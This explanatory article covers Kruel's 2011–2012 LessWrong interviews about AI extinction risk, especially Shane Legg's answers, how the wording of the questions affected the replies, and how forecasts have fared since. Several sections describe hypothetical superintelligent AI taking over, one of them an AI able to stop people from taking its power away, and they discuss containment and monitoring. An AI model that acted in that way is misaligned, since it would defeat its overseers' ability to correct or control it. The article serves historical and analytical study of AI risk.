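# The LessWrong interviews asking AI researchers about human extinction, 2011–2012

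## Who asked the researchers, and what exactly was asked

Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, who posted on the internet forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed scientists a short list of questions about artificial intelligence and published their replies. One question, whose wording varied, was how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. LessWrong lists 36 people he interviewed. Most were computer scientists, but the list also includes a mathematician (Timothy Gowers), a statistician (Larry Wasserman) and a historian (Richard Carrier). Their answers on extinction ranged from "zero" to "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and many interviewees gave no number.

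LessWrong described itself as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that received about $432,000 in gifts in 2009 and has since become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute argued, roughly, that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, a machine about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. Such a machine could rewrite its own program (self-modification), and since each improvement would make it better at finding the next one, it might far surpass human ability, perhaps quickly. It would then pursue whatever goals it had, and if its builders had got those goals wrong, people might not survive. The institute therefore wanted researchers to solve "Friendly AI" first, and ideally to prove, before anyone ran the machine,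 that it would not harm people or their values. Kruel's questions follow this argument almost step by step, and they can look odd to anyone who doesn't know it.

In 2011, computers played chess better than any person, IBM's Watson had just beaten human champions on a television quiz show, and Google was developing self-driving cars, but each of these systems did only one thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason and learn across many fields, was a marginal subject even among AI researchers.

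### Kruel and his two aims

Kruel was an amateur. On 10 June 2011 he posted *Help writing Marvin Minsky*, which asked LessWrong readers to improve his first email. After one of them accused him of letting his own scepticism show in a question, he admitted in the comments that his point of view was "uneducated" and that, when he drafted the questions, he had not yet read the long debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how fast an AI might improve itself.

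He was sceptical, though he had donated to the Singularity Institute a few times and thought its work was important. He considered the idea that people might stumble on a simple algorithm able to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability "pure speculation", but worth taking seriously. He worried more about a nearer danger, that people would use automated science to make discoveries in biology and nanotechnology and do great harm with them. In an exchange with a mathematician who had interviewed Yudkowsky, he said that the institute deserved funding but did not need another $100,000 on top of what he put at $500,000 a year. He added that he was asking people like the mathematician to judge how likely he was to be wrong.

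That remark helps explain why Kruel wrote to researchers. He compared AI risk to climate change, where he could not check the calculations himself and so went with the experts. On AI, he found that people who had worked out the theory of very general AI systems disagreed with those who called such research dangerous. He leaned towards the former while still giving the latter some weight. Since he treated expert opinion as evidence, writing to experts was a sensible way to collect it.

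But he also wanted to change what they believed, or at least what they thought about. Above the interviews he wrote that he was emailing experts "to raise and estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". He mentioned only raising awareness when he asked LessWrong readers for help with the first draft, and only estimating it in the draft itself and the later emails to experts. Under one of the first interviews he explained that he was asking "to make those people think about risks from AI" without implying that they were wrong. He said he was well placed to do this because he had no tie to the institute and was critical of LessWrong. When a reader later objected that researchers would not know what "provably friendly" meant, he replied that this hardly mattered. He thought their interpretations of the phrase would be interesting, and "the important part" was that they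 encountered the concept at all.

So the emails were meant to persuade researchers as well as survey them, and those aims conflict. A pollster who wants to know what people think uses terms they already use, but Kruel sometimes kept a term because it was unfamiliar. A few questions from a stranger probably didn't change many professors' minds, but a puzzling phrase can easily lead people to answer about the phrase itself.

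Some readers worried about the persuasion for other reasons. Kruel offered to send a follow-up question to Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of his first respondents, saying that at worst Schmidhuber would have no time. Carl Shulman, a LessWrong regular, disagreed. He wrote that unsolicited emails can convey little and have little credibility, and that criticism from laymen might put able researchers off the whole subject shortly before the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an academic book on it. Another commenter in the thread defended the interviews on narrower grounds. The aim, this commenter said, was to learn whether academics considered AI an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or something comparably final), so it did not matter how poor their past predictions had been.

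### The email

Kruel's first draft, long and rather anxious, was addressed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Kruel apologised for intruding, cited a leading textbook's statement that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race, described the Singularity Institute's mission, and asked Minsky to answer "with this in mind". He then listed ten references, several to the institute's own material. He also said he was not associated with the institute and promised not to use the replies to cast "a damning light" on anyone.

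Most of this was cut after readers objected. One reader, who did not want to see primed estimates, asked whether the passage on the institute was meant to prime Minsky. Another thought it patronising to send a man of Minsky's standing basic material that no journal had reviewed. A third said that the promise was so insistent that it invited doubt. Readers also objected to the opening question, which asked whether the recipient agreed that risks from AI "have to be taken very seriously". Few people want a stranger to think that they take risks lightly, so the question leads them to say yes. The first interview, which Kruel published the next day, did not include it.

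LessWrong reproduces the version of the email that Kruel settled on, with the subject line "Questions regarding possible risks from artificial intelligence". Kruel told each recipient that he was trying to learn about the academic perception of AGI and its possible risks, and that he was curious about the opinion of "a noted expert". He asked for permission to publish the answers. He said that this was an informal interview for LessWrong, and that he was not a journalist, represented no publication and had no formal academic relationship. He also offered further reading and listed the people he had interviewed so far.

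Respondents to this email wrote for publication under their own names, where colleagues and strangers on a forum could read their answers. Someone who privately feared extinction might hesitate to put a figure on it there, and someone who thought the topic silly might be more polite than in private. Kruel also listed his earlier interviewees, so later respondents could look up what others had said, and their answers may not be fully independent. Cutting the material on the Singularity Institute removed the statement that Kruel did not belong to it, and a professor who followed the link to LessWrong could easily have assumed that he did.

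The quality of the questions was disputed. Somebody edited the wiki page for the series, LessWrong's *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, to call it "unreflective, poorly thought-out", but the words were later removed. Kruel replied on the page's LessWrong discussion tab that he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times, though he did not accept every suggestion. His record supports his account of that effort. He also called the questions "neutral and to the point", but whether they were depends on the version.

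### Whom he wrote to, and when the posts appeared

Kruel had no sampling frame, such as the membership of a professional society or the authors at a conference. He admitted that he did not know of many AGI researchers and welcomed a list of targets from readers. One reader proposed Schmidhuber, and Kruel emailed him. Another supplied eighteen names, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. None of the eighteen is among the 36, and neither is Minsky. Kruel ruled out two people with strong public views on AGI, Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel, saying that everybody knew what Goertzel thought. The 36 are therefore people whom a hobbyist thought to ask and who were willing to reply in public, so percentages computed from them cannot be generalized to AI researchers.

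Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, gathered the ten interview posts on LessWrong and named six further entries that Kruel never cross-posted there. In rough order of time:

- 10 June 2011: the draft email to Minsky, with a request for corrections.
- 11 June 2011: Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis.
- 15 June 2011: Jürgen Schmidhuber, who works on self-improving and general-purpose AI.
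- 2011: Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence.
- 2011 to early 2012: Michael Littman, Richard Carrier and Abram Demski, in a post each.
- January 2012: the first two group posts, with Brandon Rohrer, Tim Finin and Pat Hayes in the first, and Nils Nilsson, Peter Bentley, David Plaisted and Hector Levesque in the second.
- Early 2012: the third group post (Paul Cohen, Alan Bundy, Pei Wang, J. Storrs Hall and William Uther) and the fourth, the largest, with ten respondents.
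- By 2013, outside LessWrong: John Laird and Kristinn Thorisson; Randal Koene and Alexey Potapov; Larry Wasserman; Mark Changizi; Matt Mahoney; Timothy Gowers.

### The other questions

Kruel always asked about extinction alongside other questions. He asked most respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. Later versions replaced "human-level" with "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, which he wrote as XiXiDu, later added "(or better, perhaps unevenly)". He also asked how likely such an AI was to modify itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours or days and, from the Legg interview on, within five years. Another question was whether it was important to make AI provably friendly before building AGI. He asked how much more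 money was needed to reduce AI risk, on a scale from "less" to "vastly more"; in a version for a LessWrong reader, the money was for the Singularity Institute. He also asked how awareness of the risks compared with the ideal level, how AI compared with other existential risks such as advanced nanotechnology, and what milestone would make the respondent expect human-level AI within five years.

In 2012 he dropped several of these questions and added two: how hard it would be to get from human-level AI to something substantially better, and whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform people at academic research.

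### The wordings of the extinction question

From the Legg interview onwards, Kruel supplemented the extinction question with a formula for a conditional probability. A conditional probability, written P(A | B) and read "the probability of A given B", is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that anybody ever builds a self-modifying AGI, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone if somebody does. These beliefs give a 10% probability of extinction given that the AGI exists, and a 4% probability (10% of 40%) of extinction from such an AGI without that assumption.

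The question went through at least five forms. The first, which Kruel sent to Franklin and Schmidhuber, had no formula.

| Wording | Known recipients | What is assumed | What is asked | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "us being wiped out by badly done AI" | Franklin, Schmidhuber | Nothing explicit; "badly done" has no definition | The chance that AI wipes us out | None |
| P(negative consequences ∣ badly done AI), and the same for "extremely negative" | Legg | Badly done AI, again without a definition | The chance of extinction ("negative") and, separately, of human suffering ("extremely negative") | None |
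| P(human extinction ∣ badly done AI) | Uther | An AGI that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous | The chance of extinction; the formula names no cause | None |
| P(human extinction by AI ∣ creation of a self-modifying AI that is "not provably non-dangerous") | Wang, Hall, Cohen | Somebody creates such an AI | The chance that AI causes extinction | None |
| The same formula, with "within 100 years" in the sentence above it | The last version of the question set | Somebody creates such an AI | The chance that AI causes extinction | 100 years, with no stated start |

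In the second wording, Kruel defined extinction as "negative" and suffering as "extremely negative", a ranking many people would reject. Anyone who skipped the bracketed definitions would probably have taken "extremely negative" to mean extinction.

The definition of "badly done" in the third wording is a bigger problem. The phrase ordinarily describes an AI with serious faults, but Kruel applied it to any self-modifying AGI that nobody had proven safe. In 2012 nobody knew how to give such a proof, so the phrase covered almost every AGI anyone could picture, including those that would turn out well. He dropped the phrase from the fourth wording and stated the condition directly, which made the question much harder to misread.

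From the second wording on, the sentence and the formula also don't match. In the sentence, Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of" such an AI, and a reader may well include in the answer the chance that nobody ever builds one. The formula excludes that chance. Two respondents could therefore have answered different questions, and unless they explained themselves, nobody can now tell which one each answered. Kruel also put the 100-year limit in the sentence but not in the formula, and he did not say whether the century begins with the email or with the creation of the AI. The starting point makes a large difference for somebody who expects AGI around 2100.

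Suppose the researcher with the 40% and 10% estimates also thinks that 7 of the 10 percentage points fall within a century of the machine's creation, and that all of the danger comes from the one AGI in four that has serious faults. Asked the first question, and assuming nothing, she says 4%. Asked the fourth, and going by the formula, she says 10%. With the time limit counted from the machine's creation, she says 7%. Asked about "badly done AI" in the everyday sense, she says 40%, because 10% is two fifths of 25%. The numbers are invented, but all four answers follow from the same beliefs. Averaging the replies to Kruel across the five wordings would mix differences of this kind with real disagreement, and the two can't be separated using the replies alone.

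## Shane Legg's answer: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

Shane Legg, the only known recipient of Kruel's second wording, answered the extinction question with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The surrounding sentences help clarify what those numbers are probabilities of, but they leave some doubt.

### Legg in 2011

Legg had finished his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in 2008. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, discards those that contradict its observations, and gives more weight to the remaining ones with shorter programs. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program, but researchers can build rough approximations. By late 2009 one of these, MC-AIXI, had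 learned noughts and crosses and simple computer games such as Pac-Man, with no built-in advice on how to play.

Legg used the same weighting to define intelligence. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its performance across all environments, and an environment counts about a thousandth as much if its shortest program is ten bits longer. Years later, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the definition was incomplete, because the length of a program depends on the machine it runs on and the theory doesn't settle which machine to use. He had therefore come to prefer measuring intelligence against human abilities.

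Kruel introduced Legg to LessWrong as a computer scientist who had written this thesis, worked on AIXI and received a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute. He did not mention DeepMind, which Legg had founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to develop AGI, according to a 2023 TIME profile. Readers could easily have taken Legg for a pure theorist, although he was already trying to build the kind of AI Kruel was asking about.

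He had also described in public how it might go wrong. David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, summarised a talk Legg gave to about 50 people in London on 31 October 2009. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would do 10^15 calculations a second, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then build brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. An algorithm that was almost human-level on a desktop might suddenly be superintelligent on a supercomputer. Legg expected no practical theory of Friendly AI to exist by then.

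### Dates, speed and the "chicken and egg" problem

Legg gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Legg (2009) had already given 2028 as his average estimate in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, an annual review of his predictions, with 2025 as the most likely year and 90% confidence in a date between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other able people disagreed, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, though he doubted that cognitive science would help much in building AGI.

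At the end of 2011, Legg again described his forecast on his blog, as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with its long tail towards later years) with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Counting from that day, such a curve puts 10% of the probability before about 2021, half before about 2027 and 90% before about 2036. In the interview he had been much less sure about the late dates, giving Kruel 2050 as the 90% date. These can't all be exact statements of one belief. He was probably more committed to the late 2020s than to the shape of the curve around them.

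The date was unremarkable among people who worked on AGI. AI Impacts (2018) describes a survey of 60 participants at the AGI-11 conference, nearly half of whom believed AGI would appear before 2030. It was eccentric outside that group, and Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent neural network researchers, had both thought him "pretty crazy" for it.

Asked about self-modification, he first complained that "human level" was vague, since a machine would surpass people at some things and lag behind them at others. He then departed from the Singularity Institute's usual story. Once a human-level AGI existed, he thought, the people who understood it were more likely than the machine itself to scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and only then would it improve itself. That self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even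 the best possible algorithm might gain less and less from extra computing power. The Halloween talk has the same order of events, with researchers moving the algorithm to the bigger computer.

Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" in whether provably friendly AI had to come before AGI. Legg, whose thesis had proposed a measure of intelligence, said researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level AI would work, so he asked how they could make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth pursuing, but that abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI would be "very shaky". One LessWrong reader thought he had conflated understanding AGI with building it. The reader argued that researchers could study a space of possible designs, verify that the space is safe, and only then explore inside it. That is a fair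 distinction, but it doesn't fully answer Legg, because researchers would need to know roughly what the designs look like before they could verify anything about them.

Legg still called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted to knowing little about pathogens. He wanted "much more" money for reducing the risk, but warned that money alone might make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, and that the serious study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people believed they might live to see AGI. But he also saw a risk in wider concern, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

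### Which extinction, and given what?

Legg said the probability of human extinction depended a lot on definitions. He thought humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He said he didn't know how likely the first was. His estimate was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he added, "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." He considered prolonged suffering quite unlikely. He thought a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently", and he did not expect anyone to deliberately design one to maximise suffering.

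Legg's phrase "the former meaning" is ambiguous. The nearest pair in his text is a year and a million years, which would make the numbers his estimate for extinction within a year of human-level AI. But Kruel's question also paired extinction with suffering, defining each in brackets, and Legg's next paragraph opens with what Kruel might mean by suffering. If "the former" refers to extinction in that pair, the numbers are for extinction with no deadline.

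The one-year reading seems clearly better. Legg had just said that extinction would probably happen eventually, which puts it above 50%, so numbers between 5% and 50% can't be his estimate for extinction at any time and from any cause. The other reading works only if he meant extinction caused by AI without saying so. He may have, since Kruel had asked about consequences "as a result of" badly done AI. But the one-year reading doesn't need that assumption, and it fits the sudden jump in the Halloween talk. The year shouldn't be taken as exactly twelve months, though, because he was contrasting it with a million years and may have meant little more than "soon afterwards".

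It is also unclear whether Legg's numbers assume that the AI is badly done. Kruel asked about "badly done AI", but Legg answered about "something like human level AI" without repeating the words "badly done". If his numbers do assume it, the risk from human-level AI in general is lower, because the AI might be done well. Otherwise, his numbers are that general risk.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the first human-level AI has an even chance of being badly done, and that only a badly done one is dangerous. Suppose also that, where a reading sets no deadline, a fifth of the danger falls within the first year. Both assumptions are invented, but the same two numbers from Legg then lead to these probabilities, all starting from the moment when human-level AI exists:

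| Reading of "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year | Extinction by AI at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year, any human-level AI | 5% to 50% | At least 5% to 50% |
| Within a year, badly done AI only | 2.5% to 25% | At least 2.5% to 25% |
| At any time, any human-level AI | 1% to 10% | 5% to 50% |
| At any time, badly done AI only | 0.5% to 5% | 2.5% to 25% |

In the middle column, the lower number is either 5% or 0.5%, depending on the reading. That tenfold difference is as large as the one between Legg's 5% and 50%.

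If Legg meant any human-level AI, and if only badly done AI is dangerous, then anyone who takes his 50% figure seriously must think there is at least a 50% chance that the AI will be badly done. If that chance were only 40%, the risk could not exceed 40% even if every badly done AI killed everyone.

To get the chance that AI kills everybody by a particular date, one has to combine these figures with the chance that human-level AI has arrived. On the first reading in the table, an even chance of arrival by 2028 gives a 2.5% to 25% chance of extinction by about 2029, and a 90% chance of arrival by 2050 gives 4.5% to 45% by about 2051. These calculations assume that an early AI is exactly as dangerous as a late one, and they keep Kruel's assumption that no other catastrophe halts progress.

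Readers also raised the question of what counts as extinction. One argued that even a machine indifferent to people would keep some alive, because human history is valuable evidence about how intelligent species arise. Another asked whether he was counting stored information and simulations as survival. The first reader replied that he expected living humans too, although he thought they would dwindle to a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem. If he was right, a world where machines had displaced nearly everyone would not count as extinction, and Legg's numbers, however they are read, would leave out most of what people fear.

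### No natural midpoint

A single figure for Legg, for use in a table or an average, depends on how one combines 5% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 27.5%. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is about 16%, which differs from each number by the same factor (a little over three). But the result nearly doubles if one averages the chances of survival instead of extinction. The chances of survival are 95% and 50%, and their geometric mean is about 69%, which leaves 31% for extinction.

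Using odds avoids this problem. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 50% is 1 to 1. The geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 4.4, or a probability of about 19%, and the result is the same whether one uses the odds for the outcome or against it.

The choice between 16%, 19% and 27.5% depends on what Legg meant by "maybe", so mathematics alone can't settle it. If he thought 5% and 50% equally likely to be the right figure, he should have bet as if the chance were 27.5%. If he thought 5% four times as likely as 50%, he should have bet as if it were 14%. He gave no weights, and he may not have meant the numbers as the ends of a range. They could be two examples of figures he couldn't rule out, in which case 2% or 70% might also have seemed possible to him. It's better to report the two numbers as he gave them, along with his remark that nobody had a good estimate.

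### What later writers kept

TIME's profile cites the LessWrong interview only for Legg's estimate of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. It omits the dates of 2018 and 2050 and the assumption that no catastrophe halts progress. Although it discusses the risks of AGI at some length, it also omits the only part of the interview where Legg put numbers on extinction.

AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an entry in an online list of failed AI forecasts, is worse. It records the interview as a prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2018, and marks the prediction as incorrect. But Legg gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, so its absence then is very weak evidence against his forecast. AGIRecord also attributes a quotation about a "modal estimate" of around 2025 to the interview. Legg didn't say this to Kruel, though he had given 2025 as his mode on his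 blog.

The extinction answer is at least as easy to distort. Legg mainly conveyed that he did not know, but "Legg: 5–50%" looks like a calculated confidence interval. It omits the year, the doubt about "badly done", the "I don't know" before the numbers and the disclaimer after them.

### How the forecasts have fared

Legg has dated his forecast to 1999 in one place and to about 2001 in another. He told Patel that he formed it after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He accepted Kurzweil's view that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms that could use ever more of both would become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. He expected that the first step would come in the 2020s, when it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and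 he guessed that this would eventually lead to AGI. When he spoke to Patel in 2023, he thought the field had reached that first step.

The large language models of the 2020s fit this argument well. Legg's nearer-term forecasts put events somewhat too early. In 2009 he predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. That year's fastest, Japan's Fugaku, reached a little under half of that on the standard test, and Frontier in the United States passed the mark in 2022. At the end of 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. Eight years later, a LessWrong reader judged that rudimentary versions of each ability existed but that nobody had tried to combine them. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, one model that handled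 images, text, video games and robot control, and some readers accepted it as the proto-AGI, about three years late.

It is harder to judge whether AI has reached the milestone Legg gave Kruel for human-level AI within five years. Legg suggested a machine that learned a really wide range of games from raw perception and transferred its understanding between them, and said only that "we'll be getting close" at that point. In 2013 DeepMind published a program that learned several Atari games from screen pixels, but it trained a separate network for each game, so nothing carried over. Gato, published in 2022, played many games with one network. If it meets the condition, the five years end in 2027, but Legg never said how many games or how much transfer he meant.

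Legg's 2028 date has hardly changed. He repeated the even odds to Patel and joked that in 2029 somebody would tell him he was wrong. AI Business reported in *DeepMind Co-founder* that he repeated them again in March 2024, but said practical deployment was "decades away" because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. By December 2025 he had made the target more precise, giving even odds of "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later. Minimal AGI seems similar to his earlier targets, since he had spoken of "roughly human level AGI" in 2009 and had given Patel a definition already close to the minimal one.

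In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to CNA, in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Keeping the same forecast for so long amounted to a substantial change of mind. He had told Kruel 10% by 2018 and 50% by 2028. If the probability is spread evenly over the years between, about 41 of the 50 percentage points had already passed by September 2026. Somebody who had learned nothing since 2011 except that AGI had not yet arrived should by then have given it only about a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, so what Legg saw in the meantime must have raised his estimate considerably. In late November Inc. Russia reported that he had gone up to 65%, after a run of scientific results obtained with AI, not all of which had passed independent checks.

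After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president declared that the age of AGI had begun. Legg disagreed, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He thought the model did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system able to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

### What he has said about risk since

There is no comparable series of numbers for extinction. In May 2023 Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could as readily sign that whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%. The same year, he told TIME there was a 70% chance that the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend would be solved by 2028. The other 30% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction, since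 AGI might not have arrived by then, and the problem could remain unsolved without killing everybody.

With real systems to study, Legg was also more specific about safety than he had been in 2011. He told Patel that containing a very capable AI was probably not a winning strategy, and that people would have to make it ethical from the start. Before acting, it should reason step by step about its options, predict the consequences of each and judge them by principles that society had chosen, while people checked the reasoning. Patel objected that a system may understand an ethical code without caring about it, and asked how one could be sure that it had learned the right values. "Yeah, that's the challenge," Legg said. He proposed testing its understanding rigorously and continuing to monitor its decisions, which would help to catch a failure but doesn't explain how to prevent one.

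His remark about culture has held up well. He recalled that DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired around 2013, would only take the job part-time because he feared that dropping his other work would hurt his career. At the Austin event in 2024, Legg said that people had long refused to work on AGI safety because they thought AGI was a century away. He told Patel that DeepMind had given AGI safety some credibility but had also sped up progress in AI capabilities, and that he found it hard to say what would have happened without the company.

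In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported on a 145-page DeepMind safety paper that Legg co-wrote. It warned of "severe harm" from AGI but, according to Fortune, did not specify how AGI might lead to human extinction. The arms race he had worried about in 2011 was by then a more familiar subject. In September 2026 Legg helped to launch the DeepMind Institute. In one of its first essays, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep their models' reasoning open to inspection, and that regulation might help. Legg said that capabilities must not outrun safety measures. The head of Anthropic, a rival company, had proposed slowing the release of the most advanced models without pausing their development, which Legg thought was "worth considering".

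## The other single-person interviews of 2011 and early 2012

Kruel interviewed five other people in separate posts. Four worked on AI: Stan Franklin, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Michael Littman and Abram Demski, who was still a doctoral student. The fifth, Richard Carrier, was a historian and philosopher. None of them gave AI close to a 50% chance of killing everyone, the higher of Legg's two estimates, though Schmidhuber answered only for the next few months. Carrier and Demski also showed how they reached their figures, so readers can check them.

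### Franklin and Schmidhuber, June 2011

Franklin, a professor of computer science at the University of Memphis, had given a keynote at a 2006 workshop that he thought was perhaps the first organised event on AGI. In *Stan Franklin on risks from AI*, he called the probability of AI wiping us out "tiny" on current evidence, but added that the harm would be so great that the expectation (the probability multiplied by the harm) was hard to estimate. With 7 billion people alive in 2011, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 7,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance to seven. Many people would call both chances tiny, so Franklin's answer leaves open how much effort the risk deserved.

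He thought an AI had essentially no chance of becoming massively superhuman within hours or days, because it would need a long period of development. He referred Kruel to an engineering committee on "autonomous mental development", a field whose researchers try to have machines acquire abilities gradually, as children do. This is a reason to expect the first such machine to take a while, but it applies less to later machines, which could run copies of the already developed program.

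Franklin asked Kruel to warn readers that his answers were "strictly half-baked" and might change radically if he thought further. One reader concluded that the answers carried no information, except that people at the University of Memphis didn't think much about safety. That seems too harsh, since Franklin knew that the 2006 workshop had held a panel on responsible AGI, and he said the day for concern "may well come". Another reader compared interviewing him to asking Ernst Mach about aeroplanes in 1900 or Ernest Rutherford about the atomic bomb in 1930.

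Asked whether researchers should first learn to make AI provably friendly, Franklin replied that "proofs occur only in mathematics". One reader agreed, comparing such a proof to a proof that a system of government will never ruin the economy. Another thought people had in mind a narrower proof, that an AI will keep its original goal however often it rewrites itself. That is a mathematical statement about a program, so Franklin's reply doesn't rule out proving it, but the proof wouldn't show that the goal is good.

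Schmidhuber had already designed a machine that relies on similar proofs. He worked at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. According to CERN's *Schmidhuber, Jürgen*, his main goal since about age 15 had been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. His Gödel machine, published in 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change is useful for whatever goal its user has given it.

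Kruel's question about being wiped out by badly done AI had no time limit. Schmidhuber added one, perhaps as a joke, and answered "Low for the next few months" (*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*). That answer is compatible with almost any view of the longer term. Someone who saw a 50% chance of extinction over the next fifty years, spread evenly, would put only 0.25% on the next three months.

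His other answers suggest there was plenty to worry about later. He rated the chance of an AI becoming massively superhuman within hours or days as "high for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's work seemed "almost there". He also thought that all attempts to make sure there would be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody published code for a practical self-improving AI that accepts any goal, many users would give it different goals, some in conflict with those of humans. The laws of physics and the available resources would then determine which AIs multiplied, and the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good. His objection, which differs from Franklin's, is that even a group that proved its own machine friendly could not make everybody else use it.

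The first reader to comment agreed with Schmidhuber about this, but was shocked that he hadn't concluded that nobody should publish such a recipe. Another saw a contradiction, because an AI that became massively superhuman within days might take over before it had any competitors. Somebody replied that the world is big, and that much depends on what robots and networks exist at the time. Schmidhuber's picture seems to require the recipe to spread faster than the first machine can exploit its lead, and he didn't say why it would.

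"Almost there" was also generous. Schmidhuber proposed starting the Gödel machine with a search method by Marcus Hutter, Legg's supervisor. For any well-defined problem, this method is nearly as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it, apart from a fixed delay that doesn't grow with the problem. Schmidhuber called the delay negligible for almost all imaginable problems, but admitted that many real problems are too small for it to be negligible. A reader pointed out that brute-force searches of this kind can involve numbers like 2^1,000,000, which is so large that it hardly matters whether the unit is seconds or ages of the universe.

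Carl Shulman suggested a more general reason to discount such optimism. At an earlier AGI conference, researchers' forecasts had clustered in the next few decades, roughly the length of their own careers, with the number dropping quickly after that. He suspected that some of them thought their own approach had a good chance of success and that nobody else's would work if theirs failed.

Kruel also put his questions to Daniel Burfoot, a reader in the same thread, who based his estimate on the number of "fundamental innovations" AI still needed, meaning advances comparable to information theory. Burfoot thought it needed three to seven more and that one arrived about every 25 years. He said this led to a date between 2050 and 2150, but counting from 2011, his assumptions give 2086 to 2186. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, asked why the rate should be constant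 when the number of people working on difficult technical problems was growing exponentially. Burfoot apparently gave no figure for extinction because he didn't understand the question well enough, though he thought it highly unlikely that an unfriendly AI would be actively malicious.

### Richard Carrier's 10^-20

Carrier told Kruel that he followed and supported the Singularity Institute's work. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080, dates similar to an AGI enthusiast's. Kruel sent him the third wording of the extinction question, in which "badly done" covered any self-modifying AGI not proven safe.

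Carrier used his own distinctions instead of that definition. He expected people to decide eventually that Homo sapiens was obsolete and turn themselves into "Homo cyberneticus", and he gave this an even chance of happening by 3000. Strictly speaking, this would also be extinction, but it would be voluntary. When discussing AI that kills people against their will, he described two types of badly done AI. Type (a) has more power than its builders think they gave it, and causes problems. Type (b) has so much more power that it can stop people from taking that power away.

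| Event | Assuming | Carrier's probability |
|---|---|---|
| People voluntarily replace themselves | Any AGI at all | Over 90% |
| Everyone dies involuntarily, with no human successors | Type (a) | Under 10^-20 |
| Everyone dies involuntarily, with no human successors | Type (b) | 33% to 67% |
| Somebody builds a type (b) AI | Nothing stated | Under 10^-20 |

A table of answers could therefore list the same man at 90% or at practically zero, depending on what "extinction" means. The probabilities of the two involuntary routes add up to less than about 1.7 × 10^-20.

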